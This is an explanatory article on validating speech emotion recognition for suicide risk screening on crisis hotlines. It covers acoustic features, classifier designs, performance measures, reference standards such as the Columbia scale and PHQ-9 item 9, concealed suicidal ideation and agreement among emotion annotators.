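# Speech emotion recognition for suicide risk screening: how it is validated and what emotion labels can show

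## What speech emotion recognition does and what suicide risk screening needs

Speech emotion recognition (SER) software assigns an emotion category, such as sadness or fear, or an emotion score to a stretch of recorded speech. The field began in the 1990s as a branch of speech processing. Its first researchers were mainly interested in human-machine interaction, and health uses came later. In *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health*, Jordan, Terrisse and colleagues (2025) screened 3,648 studies for clinical uses and kept 14: eight on depression and mood disorders, three on psychotic disorders and three on suicide risk.

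Clinicians assess suicide risk largely by asking, but patients can choose to withhold their suicidal thoughts, as Marie, Machart and colleagues (2025) point out in *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment*. Analysing the sound of the voice is attractive for suicide prevention because it might depend less on that choice. Inferring emotion from a voice, and then risk from that emotion, takes several steps, and each can fail separately.

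### From a recording to an emotion

*Deep Learning-Based Feature Fusion for Emotion Analysis and Suicide Risk Differentiation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical system, built on 80 hours of calls from 105 callers to the psychological support hotline at Beijing Huilongguan Hospital, the largest in China. The researchers cut the calls into 20,630 segments averaging about seven seconds, and three experts labelled the emotion in each. The model needed inputs of equal length, so the researchers padded shorter segments to ten seconds and discarded anything after the tenth second of longer ones.

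Next comes feature extraction, which turns each segment into numbers. The traditional features describe physical properties of the sound:

- Pitch, or fundamental frequency, is how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Energy is roughly how loud the speech is.
- Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarise how energy spreads across frequencies, on a scale that approximates human hearing. Wang and colleagues computed 13 per time step, plus two sets of 13 that track how they change.
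- Formants are the resonances of the vocal tract, which shift with its shape and tension.
- Voice quality measures include jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration to the next.

Many researchers extract acoustic features such as pitch with openSMILE, a free toolkit whose larger settings produce thousands of numbers per clip. The newer option uses the internal output of a large model already trained on other speech. Developers trained wav2vec 2.0 on unlabelled recordings by hiding parts of the signal and having the model predict them. HuBERT works on a similar principle, and Whisper is a speech-to-text model. On test segments from the Beijing hotline, wav2vec 2.0 classified 77% correctly, the Whisper versions 75% to 76% and HuBERT 73%. MFCCs alone reached 69% and pitch alone 67%. About 54% of the segments belonged to the larger class, so always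 guessing that class would have scored 54%.

The last component, the classifier, maps features to an output whose form depends on which psychological model of emotion the designers adopt. Categorical models treat emotions as separate classes. Paul Ekman's list has happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, and Robert Plutchik's adds trust and anticipation. Dimensional models place each utterance on continuous axes, usually valence (how positive or negative) and arousal (how activated). Sadness is low on both, while anger has low valence and high arousal. Wang and colleagues used only two categories, negative and non-negative.

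The choice of emotion categories matters for suicide risk because the usual ones were not designed for it. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) coded 88 SER papers and found anger in 76%, sadness in 67%, happiness in 66% and fear in only 31%. Neither Ekman's list nor Plutchik's includes hopelessness or numbness. A classifier would probably label a flat voice sad or neutral, and a neutral label is no reason to be reassured about a suicidal caller.

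A whole call still needs one result, so most systems average the segment scores or take a vote across segments. In *Affective and Cognitive Distortions-Aided Suicide Risk Prediction for Long-Form Speech*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that hotline calls last 20 to 120 minutes and may contain few telling moments, which averaging dilutes. Their system models the links between segments instead.

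### Where the idea came from

Clinicians used patients' voices to judge suicide risk before software did. In *Analysis of vocal tract characteristics for near-term suicidal risk assessment* (2001), Özdaş, Shiavi and colleagues report that one of them, reviewing his clinical practice, noticed that successful predictions of suicidality had often rested on the patient's voice, whatever the patient was saying. In *Acoustical correlates of near-term suicidal risk* (1999), the same group noted that clinicians had unanimously picked out a "hollow," "toneless" sound as the most compelling feature. One clinician in the group, Stephen Silverman, had already patented a way to measure something like it. His *Method for detecting suicidal predisposition* (1992) relies on utterances varying little in loudness and fading slowly at the end.

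These are remembered successes, with no count of the patients with hollow voices who were at no particular risk, or of the high-risk patients who sounded ordinary. Acoustic studies from around 2000 tried to improve on this. *Acoustical properties of speech as indicators of depression and suicidal risk* (France, Shiavi and colleagues, 2000) compared 24 men without a disorder, 21 men with major depression and 22 men at high near-term risk. Formants and the distribution of power across frequencies separated the groups best, and pitch generally did not help. The study's sample of women included no high-risk patients.

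Progress after that did not keep pace with the number of papers. Iyer and Meyer (2022), in *Detection of Suicide Risk Using Vocal Characteristics*, reviewed 21 studies and found that 15 drew participants from one of two old collections of recordings. They judged the risk of bias moderate in nine studies and high in twelve. Marie and colleagues reviewed 33 studies up to 2024 and found a median sample of 67 people.

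Gideon, Schatten and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion Recognition from Natural Phone Conversations*, argued that suicidal speech is hard to identify directly because the characteristics of speech change much faster than suicidal thoughts do. Emotion also changes quickly, and suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) is associated with difficulty regulating it. So they set out to recognise emotion first and then compare it between people with and without recent ideation.

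### Screening, diagnosis, prediction and monitoring

Papers in this area use these four words loosely, and a tool that does one of the jobs may be useless for another.

**Screening** sorts a group of people into those who need a closer assessment now and those who probably do not. For example, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Detect Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans*, Belouali and colleagues (2020) collected 515 recordings from 94 veterans and counted a veteran as suicidal at the time of recording if they answered anything other than "not at all" to the relevant item of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. A classifier trained on these labels can at best predict how a veteran would answer that item.

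Suicide risk is not a disorder that can be diagnosed, and many people with depression are not suicidal, so a classifier that distinguishes depressed speakers from healthy ones may not measure suicide risk at all.

**Prediction** concerns what happens after the recording. Song and colleagues train their system on callers' outcomes over the following 12 months, which psychiatrists confirmed.

**Monitoring** follows one person over time and looks for change. Gideon and colleagues had this use in mind, since a phone can collect speech passively. Monitoring has an advantage over a single recording because the person's earlier speech serves as the comparison.

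Papers sometimes describe screening as prediction. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, say they aim to predict suicide risk, but their classifier reproduces raters' judgement of the same call. Matching that judgement does not show what the callers went on to do.

### Why hotlines

Most recent proposals concern crisis hotlines, because telephone counsellors cannot see the caller and have only the voice and the words to judge by. Callers are usually anonymous, time is limited, and often there is no second contact. Su and colleagues add that hotlines reach people who have told nobody else and may not seek help from health services. Staffing is another reason, since demand for mental health services has outgrown the supply of trained people, according to *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support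 hotlines with pre-trained models*.

Hotlines are also useful to researchers because a service that records its calls has both speech and risk ratings for the same conversations. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) contrasts these calls, in which a trained operator rates the risk during the conversation, with the social media posts and clinical notes used in most language-based work on suicide risk.

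The sound quality is poor, though. Su and colleagues used calls sampled at 8 kHz, several times lower than the rate of laboratory recordings, and the callers phoned from wherever they were. Fifty standard acoustic features, like those earlier researchers had tried on interview recordings, gave at most 49% accuracy on these calls.

### Two routes from voice to risk

Researchers have taken two broad approaches. In the **direct design**, a classifier predicts a risk category from acoustic features, without using emotion labels. Su and colleagues, for example, took 164 calls that raters had clearly sorted into low or high risk and extracted 273 clips in which callers spoke about suicide. They used openSMILE to compute 6,373 features per clip and kept 50. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified 75% of the test clips correctly.

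In the **two-stage design**, one model assigns emotions and a second analysis relates those emotions to risk. After training their emotion model, Wang and colleagues ran it on calls from another 46 people. They counted the negative segments in each call and measured how sharply the emotion score changed between consecutive segments, then compared these measures between callers who did and did not show suicidal behaviour in the next 12 months. Nfissi, Bouachir and colleagues (2024) concentrate on the emotion stage in *Unlocking the Emotional States of High-Risk Suicide Callers through Speech Analysis*.

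Some designs fall between the two. Song and colleagues feed emotion features into a risk model alongside the caller's words and general speech features. Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, turn non-verbal vocal cues into written notes, which a language model reads with the transcript to rate the crisis level. The terminology can also be confusing, because Jordan and colleagues use "direct SER" when emotion recognition is an explicit step, so their "direct" studies are the two-stage ones.

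The two-stage design has two advantages. A call yields one risk label but many emotion labels (nearly 200 per caller in the Beijing data), which gives a classifier far more to learn from. A counsellor can also check a label such as "frightened" against what she hears, which she can't do in the same way with a risk score of 0.7.

The price is three gaps, and a validator has to close each of them.

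The classifier has to predict the emotion that human listeners would perceive in a speech segment. On the Beijing hotline, the best models misclassified about one in four segments when choosing between only two labels.

Listeners report how someone sounds, which may not be how the person feels. Wong and colleagues found that 64% of the SER papers in their survey used at least one of six popular datasets. Four of those six contain acted speech, and people other than the speakers often supplied or checked the labels. Of the sixteen papers that cited healthcare as a motivation, eleven tested on almost entirely acted speech. Some researchers ask the speakers instead. Gideon and colleagues trained on participants' own reports of their emotions, although self-reports bring back the problem of what people choose to disclose.

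**From felt emotion to risk.** Even software that identified callers' emotions perfectly could not determine suicide risk from distress alone, because most people who call a crisis line are distressed and many of them are in no danger of acting on suicidal thoughts. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their two groups of callers on either measure.

Losses at the three gaps multiply. In an invented example, the software's output correlates 0.7 with perceived emotion, perceived emotion correlates 0.6 with felt emotion, and felt emotion correlates 0.4 with risk. If each link is linear and the output relates to risk only through this chain, the correlation between output and risk is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.17, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in risk. A tool can therefore have respectable results at every step and still provide almost no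 information about who is in danger.

It is also uncertain whether the clinicians were hearing emotion. France and colleagues interpret their results as support for theories that depression and suicidality centre on psychomotor disturbance, a change in movement that also affects the muscles of speech. If those theories are right, a two-stage tool loses part of the signal when it reduces the voice to an emotion. The direct design keeps that part but makes it harder to tell what the classifier has detected. Su and colleagues interpret two of their three most important features as signs of emotional valence, based on earlier research on other recordings. They could not confirm this with their own data, which had no emotion labels.

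### Measures of performance

Every measure in this field is calculated from a table of counts. Su and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.75, a sensitivity of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.70 for their best model. The counts below are reconstructed from those scores, and a table with one more correctly classified low-risk clip would match the scores equally well.

| | Tool flags as high risk | Tool does not flag | Total |
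|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judged high risk | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Raters judged low risk | 9 | 26 | 35 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 56 |

- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of truly high-risk cases that the tool flags: 16/21 = 0.76.
- **Specificity** is the share of cases not at high risk that the tool leaves alone: 26/35 = 0.74.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged cases that are truly high risk: 16/25 = 0.64. Unlike the two above, it falls when high risk is rare.
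- **F1** combines sensitivity and PPV in one number. It is twice the true positives, divided by that same figure plus all the errors: 32/(32 + 9 + 5) = 0.70.

The 56 cases are clips, and one caller can contribute several. With only 21 high-risk clips, correctly identifying one more would raise sensitivity by almost five percentage points.

F1 does not count the 26 clips that the tool correctly did not flag. It also depends on which class counts as positive, and some researchers average it over all classes (macro F1), as Chiba and colleagues did when they reported 0.802 for three crisis levels. These differences can make comparisons misleading. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 79.13% for their combined model, against 76.96% for wav2vec 2.0 alone, although the combined model's accuracy was lower. Accuracy, recall and F1 are nearly identical for wav2vec 2.0, as tends to happen when scores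 are averaged over both classes, but not for the combined model. If the two F1 scores were calculated differently, the two-point gain means little.

**AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 21 high-risk and 35 low-risk clips, there are 735 pairs of one high-risk and one low-risk clip. AUC uses the tool's scores before a cut-off is set, so it does not come from a single table. Jordan and colleagues quote an AUC of 0.80 for the work on veterans, with sensitivity 0.86 and specificity 0.70 at the chosen cut-off. A different cut-off would have changed the sensitivity and specificity but not the AUC.

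**Kappa** measures agreement beyond chance, between two raters or between a tool and a rater. In the table, the tool and the raters agree on 42 of 56 clips, or 0.75. Given how often each labels a clip "high risk", chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.51. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance, which is (0.75 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or 0.49. The 18 human raters in the same study reached a kappa of 0.77 among themselves, but on a trial set of only ten recordings.

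## Choosing the risk to be detected and the record it is checked against

Su and colleagues defined "high risk" by the raters' judgment of a call. Other researchers use the term for an answer on a questionnaire or a suicide attempt months after the recording. A voice might carry information about one of these outcomes but not another, so validators first have to decide which outcome the tool should detect, in which people and over what period. They then have to choose the reference standard, the independent record used to determine whether the outcome was present.

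### Outcome, population and period

Most studies choose one of four outcomes. Current ideation is the easiest to establish, because someone can ask the speaker about it on the day of the recording. It is also the broadest, ranging from a fleeting wish to be dead to a settled intention with a plan. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that the odds of later suicide were about 8.5 times as high among people who reported a plan. The figure was 3.2 for ideation in studies that did not specify its type. Only four studies covered plans, so the 8.5 is a rough estimate.

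Imminent risk usually means stated intent, a plan and the means to carry it out, but definitions vary. Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer (2022), in *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, classed Australian callers as at imminent risk if they confirmed suicidal thoughts, a plan and available means. Su and colleagues also looked for preparation to act within 72 hours or an attempt in the previous two weeks. A caller with a plan and the means who had made no preparations could therefore count as a positive case in the Australian study but not in the Chinese one.

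A past suicide attempt can be dated, and it raises later risk. But a recording made today may show little sign of an attempt made six years ago, and a counsellor can just ask about it. A classifier trained on this outcome could easily learn to detect other things that distinguish people who have attempted suicide, such as long illness or medication.

Suicidal behaviour during follow-up, meaning attempts and deaths in a fixed period after the recording, comes closest to what a service wants to prevent, but data on it are slow and expensive to collect.

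Whom a study includes matters as much as which outcome it uses. Among people who later died by suicide in the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, 46% of psychiatric patients had expressed suicidal ideation, compared with 22% of people in other settings. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed only young callers whom a hotline had already rated high risk. The factors that distinguish these callers from one another may not distinguish them from the hotline's other callers.

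### The Columbia scale

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is a structured interview. The interviewer rates suicidal ideation on five levels, from a wish to be dead to intent with a specific plan, and asks how frequent and controllable the thoughts are. Attempts and preparations are recorded in a separate part of the scale, so a validator can analyse thoughts and behaviour separately.

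Trained raters can apply it consistently, at least on small samples. Six researchers on the Australian study reached a kappa of 0.92 on 12 recordings. They were rating what callers had told a counsellor, so their agreement does not show whether the callers' answers were true.

The scale is much weaker at predicting what happens next. Among patients at a psychiatric emergency unit in Stockholm, high scores were associated with a fourfold increase in the risk of suicide within a week (Karolinska Institutet, 2021), but only seven of the 13 patients who died in that week had scored at or above the cut-off. Of the 30 who died within a month, 16 had. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same patients, so it would probably perform slightly worse on a new group.

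*Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours* covers Swedish adults who came to psychiatric emergency services after self-harm. A low cut-off on the part of the C-SSRS that measures the intensity of ideation identified 82% of those who attempted suicide or died by suicide in the next six months, with a specificity of 34%. A high cut-off identified 47%, with a specificity of 68%. No cut-off in between gave both a sensitivity and a specificity above 60%. A voice tool that matched this score perfectly would have the same sensitivity and specificity.

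### Item 9 of the PHQ-9

Item 9 of the PHQ-9 supplied the labels for the recordings of US veterans. It takes a few seconds to complete. People report how often in the last two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, choosing one of four answers from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Because the item combines the two kinds of thought, someone who self-harms without wanting to die can truthfully give a positive answer.

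The answers are informative about groups of patients. Simon, Coleman and colleagues (2016), in *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death*, linked 1.2 million questionnaires from 509,945 outpatients in four US health systems to medical and death records. The estimated risk of a suicide attempt over two years was about 0.5% after an answer of "not at all" and 3.5% after "nearly every day".

Item 9 also misses many people whom other questions find. In *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk*, 116 of 727 hospital inpatients screened positive on questionnaires designed for suicide risk, and 73 of those 116 had not endorsed item 9. Part of that gap is probably because the other questionnaires are broader in scope. Still, a validator who had relied on item 9 would have labelled most of the at-risk group as negative.

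### Counsellors' ratings on a hotline

A hotline that rates every caller's suicide risk can use those ratings as a reference standard. The Beijing hotline's ratings are unusually well documented. Its counsellors score callers from 0 to 16 on a 12-element scale that includes suicidal ideation, suicide plans and severity of depression. *Predictive value of suicidal risk assessment* (Tong, Yin and colleagues, 2023) checked these scores against what callers did over the following 12 months.

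| Counsellor's rating (score) | Callers assessed | Callers followed up | Attempted or died by suicide within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (8–16) | 5,822 | 4,076 | 15.1% |
| Moderate (4–7) | 11,791 | 3,258 | 5.1% |
| Low (0–3) | 3,733 | 1,535 | 1.3% |

The steep gradient is good evidence that the ratings contain information about future behaviour. Tong and colleagues treated "high" as a positive test and calculated a sensitivity of 56.4%, a specificity of 74.9% and a PPV of 14.4%. More than two in five of the callers who went on to a suicidal act had not been rated high, and about six in seven of those rated high did not go on to one.

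These figures are weighted because the team scheduled follow-up for all high-risk callers but only half of the others, so high-risk callers are over-represented among those followed. Without weighting, the followed callers in the table give a sensitivity of about 77% and a specificity of about 57%. Any tool tested on such data, including a voice classifier, needs the same correction, or its figures will not reflect how it would perform across all of a hotline's callers.

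Less is known about how closely two counsellors would agree when assessing the same caller. Song, Zhao and colleagues argue in *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (2024) that the accuracy of scale-based assessment varies widely with the operator's expertise. Less is also known about short calls. Shen, Zhang and colleagues excluded calls under ten minutes from the Beijing recordings they selected for *Establishment and psychometric characteristics of emotional words list for suicidal risk assessment* (2022), mostly because these calls lacked a risk score and follow-up data. Callers who hang up early may well differ in risk from those who stay on the line.

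### Follow-up interviews and records

In the Beijing follow-up described by Shen and colleagues, a research assistant phones the caller and asks whether they have attempted suicide since the original call or the last follow-up. If so, the assistant asks for details to establish whether the act was a suicide attempt. If the caller can't be reached and a relative answers, the assistant asks whether the caller has died by suicide.

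Unlike a counsellor's rating, this record is independent of the original conversation. It still depends on disclosure, because a caller who hid suicidal thoughts can also hide an attempt. It also depends on reaching people. Shen and colleagues followed up 48 of their 63 callers at least once, and Tong and colleagues had 12-month data for 70% of the callers with high ratings. People who have died, moved or become too unwell to pick up the phone may be over-represented among the missing callers, and nobody knows by how much.

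Medical records avoid some of these problems but miss some attempts. Simon and colleagues identified attempts from diagnosis codes, and estimated from a review of 200 patient records that about 94% of the cases found this way were real. But in the four health systems, between 11% and 26% of hospital and emergency visits for injury or poisoning had no code for the cause, so some attempts went uncounted. Attempts that never led to medical care are also missing from the records.

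Intervention complicates both methods. Hotlines offer more help to the callers they consider most at risk. If that help prevents an attempt, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the follow-up record. Simon and colleagues note that most of the clinicians in their study knew the patients' answers and could act on them.

### How often people deny suicidal thoughts before they die

Every reference standard except death records depends partly on what people are willing to disclose. In the study by Simon and colleagues, 36% of the people who died by suicide within 30 days of completing a questionnaire had answered "not at all" to item 9, as had 39% of those who attempted suicide in that period.

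The proportion was higher among US veterans. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* covers 391,492 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, of whom 310 died by suicide within two years. On their most recent questionnaire, 222 of the 310 (71.6%) had answered "not at all". So had 19 of the 31 who died within 30 days (61%) and three of the six who died within a week. These last two groups are small, but their answers do not suggest that people reliably become more open as suicide approaches.

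Adolescents show a similar pattern for attempts. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 67.9% of those who attempted suicide within a year had reported no thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9. Across the 71 studies in the meta-analysis by McHugh and colleagues, about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation when assessed earlier. The share who had expressed it ranged from 0% to 97% in individual studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular service.

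Many of these people may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later, particularly where months passed between the questionnaire and the death. Others hide their thoughts, and veterans in an earlier study gave shame, privacy and worry about the consequences of disclosure as reasons. The data cannot separate the two groups, which matters because a voice tool has some chance of detecting distress that a person is hiding but none of detecting distress that has not yet begun.

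Callers to a suicide hotline have chosen to seek help, so they may be less likely to deny suicidal thoughts than outpatients filling in a routine form. But Iyer and colleagues list callers' reluctance to voice suicidal intent among the main difficulties of assessment by phone.

### Why a hotline rating cannot reveal concealed risk

Most hotline datasets can't show whether a voice tool finds callers who hide their suicidal thoughts, because the risk ratings are based mainly on what callers said. A caller who denies a plan will tend to get a low score, and that score becomes the "correct" answer in both the training and test data.

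An invented example shows how this affects the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 callers are truly at high risk. Sixty of them say so and are rated high risk, while the other 40 conceal it and are rated low risk. Tool A flags exactly the 60 who disclosed their risk, while Tool B flags all 100.

| | Checked against the ratings | Checked against true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A (flags 60) | Sensitivity 100%, PPV 100% | Sensitivity 60%, PPV 100% |
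| Tool B (flags 100) | Sensitivity 100%, PPV 60% | Sensitivity 100%, PPV 100% |

Tool B does what a hotline would want, but it scores worse than Tool A against the ratings because its 40 most valuable detections are counted as errors. A developer who chose between the tools on rating data would keep Tool A, which adds nothing to what the counsellor had already written down.

Adding raters doesn't help when callers deny having suicidal thoughts. When Iyer and colleagues had psychologists score the calls again with the C-SSRS, the psychologists heard the same denials in the same recordings. As noted in the study of veterans, comparing one questionnaire with another has the same weakness, since both depend on a person's willingness to report suicidal thoughts.

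Counsellors listen to tone as well as words, and the Beijing scale covers more than ideation, so a rating does not depend only on what the caller discloses. A model trained on ratings might also give high scores to callers who conceal their risk, despite their low-risk labels, if they sound like callers who disclose it and are few enough, but the ratings can never show that this has happened.

Follow-up data can show whether a tool adds to the counsellor's judgement, which agreement with the counsellor's rating cannot. The useful cases are callers whom the counsellor did not rate high risk but who later attempted or died by suicide. By the percentages that Tong and colleagues report, about 186 of the callers they followed were such cases, 166 rated moderate and 20 rated low. Some were concealing their risk and others got worse afterwards, but a tool would add something if it scored these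 callers higher than the rest of the moderate and low groups. The choice of record can also change whether an emotion appears useful for detecting risk. In the recordings that Shen and colleagues studied, despair tracked the risk score well but did not clearly separate callers who later attempted suicide from those who didn't.

### A state that lasts hours and a label that covers a year

Suicidal thoughts can rise and subside within hours, but a 12-month outcome gives each caller one label for the whole year. Suppose a woman phones in acute crisis on Monday, phones again much calmer on Thursday, and attempts suicide seven months later. Both calls are labelled positive, so a tool that correctly detects acute crisis on Monday and none on Thursday would be marked wrong about the second call. A tool that detects lasting vulnerability should give both calls a high score, which would match the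 labels but would not help in deciding whether to send an ambulance on Thursday.

Testing for a fast-changing state therefore takes several recordings of each person, each with a rating of suicidal ideation made within minutes. The tool's score should rise and fall with that person's own ratings. Comparing different people isn't enough, because a tool could do well by recognising voices that always sound unhappy. The ratings are still self-reports, so people can conceal their ideation. For a slowly changing risk, one recording per person and a long follow-up are enough, and the score should stay roughly stable from one call to the next.

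Researchers disagree about whether short-term risk is predictable. Simon and colleagues say that predicting it is not feasible with any assessment, and regard frequent thoughts of death or self-harm as a sign of enduring vulnerability. Patients who reported such thoughts "nearly every day" initially had about ten times the "not at all" group's risk of an attempt, and still had about four times the risk after 18 months, too slow a decline to reflect only a passing crisis. Galynker, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, attribute the difficulty to the tools instead, and criticise the field's reliance on self-reported ideation. Suicide crisis syndrome is a proposed diagnosis for an acute state in which a person feels trapped and desperate.

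Melzer (2024), in a review also titled *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, found 21 studies that mostly support the syndrome's ability to predict suicidal behaviour in the short term. All but three took place in the United States, with psychiatric patients already at high risk. The syndrome is an appealing target for speech emotion recognition because feeling trapped is closer to an emotion than having a plan is. But much of this research uses a questionnaire, so it still depends on what people report. People may be more willing to admit feeling trapped than thinking about suicide, and it would be worth testing whether this is true of hotline callers.

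Longer follow-up also requires fewer participants. In the data from Simon and colleagues, about 1 in 500 patients who answered "nearly every day" attempted suicide within a week, so observing 100 such attempts would take around 50,000 questionnaires with that answer. On the Beijing hotline, observing 100 suicidal acts within 12 months would take about 660 callers with a high rating. The two populations differ, but the gap is large enough to explain why researchers who want behavioural outcomes settle for a year of follow-up, even when their tool is meant to assess risk over the next hour.

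### Writing down the intended use

These choices belong in a short statement written before anyone trains a model. A statement such as "The tool uses AI to detect suicide risk from the caller's voice and supports counsellors in real time" is too vague, because almost any positive result would seem to support it, including one from a classifier that separates depressed speakers from healthy ones.

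An invented statement for a hotline like Beijing's could look like this:

> The tool analyses recorded calls in Mandarin from adults who phone about their own distress and stay on the line for at least ten minutes. It covers only callers whom the counsellor has rated low or moderate risk. Each night it marks the calls of those in this group it estimates are most likely to attempt suicide or die by suicide in the next 12 months. A senior counsellor listens to the marked calls the next day and decides whether to offer a follow-up call. The tool does not lower a counsellor's rating, trigger an emergency response or estimate risk over the next few hours.

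The outcome determines the reference standard, which is interviews over 12 months by staff who do not know the tool's result, plus a check of death records where the law allows it. A follow-up call the next day also fits the label, since it is a reasonable response to a risk that lasts for months but a poor one to an emergency.

The restriction to low and moderate ratings matters most, because it means the tool has to detect the callers whom the existing assessment misses. Even 95% accuracy in distinguishing high-rated from low-rated calls would not show that a model works for this use, because the high-rated callers are outside it. The restriction also helps determine how big the study has to be. About 4% of the callers whom Tong and colleagues followed in these two groups went on to a suicidal act, so observing 100 acts would mean following roughly 2,500 callers for a year.

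## Labelling emotion in speech and measuring label noise

The reference standard determines which callers count as at risk. A two-stage tool also needs an emotion label for each segment of speech. Nobody can check these labels against a death record or a follow-up interview, so they depend on people's judgments, which often differ.

### Who supplies the label

When a researcher tells an actor to sound afraid and labels the clip "fear", the label records the instruction. Busso and colleagues (2008) rejected this kind of label for *IEMOCAP*, a set of recordings of ten actors that became one of the field's standard test sets. The performance may not convey the intended emotion, and listeners may hear different emotions in it.

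Labels from outside listeners record how a speaker comes across. Six students labelled IEMOCAP, with three rating each of the 10,039 speaking turns. They watched the video in order, so they could also use the actors' faces and the earlier conversation. A classifier that receives only the audio of one turn therefore lacks some of the information behind the labels it is meant to predict.

Clinicians and hotline staff are outside listeners too, but they can work with categories closer to suicide risk, such as despair. Their experience may also bias them, because a caller who talks about suicide may sound more despairing to someone who knows what such talk often means. Some experts rate crisis level instead of emotion, as two senior assessors did for *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*. They rated 154 whole calls, about 100 hours of speech.

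Speakers can also label their own emotions, as participants did in the study by Gideon and colleagues. These labels come closest to what the person felt, but they depend on the speaker recognising the emotion and being willing to report it.

Busso and Narayanan (2008, *The expression and perception of emotions*) asked six of the IEMOCAP actors to label their own improvised turns. Listeners' labels matched the majority label 79% of the time, and the actors' own labels matched it 60% of the time, with individual actors ranging from 44% to 79%. That comparison favours the listeners, because their votes produced the majority label, so the researchers also measured how kappa changed when they added one person's labels to everyone else's. Adding a listener raised kappa by 0.009 on average, and adding the actor lowered it by 0.022. These changes are small, but kappa fell for all six actors.

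The actors also chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the listeners, and wrote in labels such as "irritation". When both groups rated valence and arousal on scales, the actors were about as close to the listeners as the listeners were to each other. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from naming the emotion. These results come from six people performing improvised scenes, so they are weak evidence about callers in distress, some of whom are trying to sound calm.

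### How far listeners agree

The kappa worked out earlier compared a tool with one set of ratings. Researchers with three or more annotators usually report Fleiss' kappa, which uses the average agreement over all pairs of annotators:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed share of agreeing pairs and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose three listeners label ten segments as neutral, sad or fearful:

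| Number of segments | Votes on each | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | neutral, neutral, neutral | 1 |
| 2 | sad, sad, sad | 1 |
| 1 | sad, sad, neutral | 1/3 |
| 1 | neutral, neutral, sad | 1/3 |
| 1 | sad, sad, fearful | 1/3 |
| 1 | sad, fearful, neutral | 0 |

The last column averages 0.70 over the ten segments. Of the 30 votes, 16 are neutral, 12 sad and 2 fearful, so two votes drawn at random would match with probability (16/30)² + (12/30)² + (2/30)² = 0.449. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.449)/(1 − 0.449) = 0.46.

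A researcher can raise kappa without collecting new labels. Dropping the one segment with no majority label raises it to 0.58. Keeping all ten segments and merging "sad" and "fearful" into "negative" instead raises it to 0.60.

Published kappa values also depend on which turns are included and how emotions are grouped. Busso and colleagues report a kappa of 0.27 for all turns in IEMOCAP and 0.40 for the 74.6% on which the listeners reached a majority. Merging happiness with excitement, and grouping fear, disgust and surprise as "other", raises these values to 0.35 and 0.48. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) quotes 0.48 for IEMOCAP next to 0.23 for MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech. Comparing 0.27 with 0.23 is probably fairer, and suggests that the two are about equally difficult to label.

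According to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), at least five crowd workers label each MSP-Podcast clip by choosing one main emotion from nine options. Even so, 19.4% of the clips had no agreed label.

Agreement can be much higher than this. In *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), three annotators sorted speech into angry, calm and panic with an agreement of 0.86, but those categories are few and distinct. Agreement on real emergency calls falls in between. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) reports a kappa for the main emotion of 0.61 for callers and 0.35 for the agents who answered them. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023), a later study of the same calls, reports 0.54 for callers and 0.35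 for agents.

| Speech | Annotators and categories | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, actors | 3 per turn, 10 options | 0.27 |
| MSP-Podcast | at least 5 per clip, 9 options | 0.23 |
| Emergency calls, callers | 7 broad classes | 0.54–0.61 |
| Emergency calls, agents | 7 broad classes | 0.35 |
| Beijing hotline, two calls | 7 raters, 11 words | 0.42 |
| Vietnamese speech | 3 raters, 3 classes | 0.86 |

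The emergency-call figures depend on the researchers' decision to merge despair, resignation and disappointment into "sadness". The kappa therefore doesn't show whether listeners can tell a disappointed caller from a despairing one, which is the distinction a counsellor on a suicide hotline would care about.

Agreement is also low when annotators rate speech on scales instead of choosing named emotions. For MSP-Podcast, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.33 for valence, 0.27 for arousal and 0.21 for dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds).

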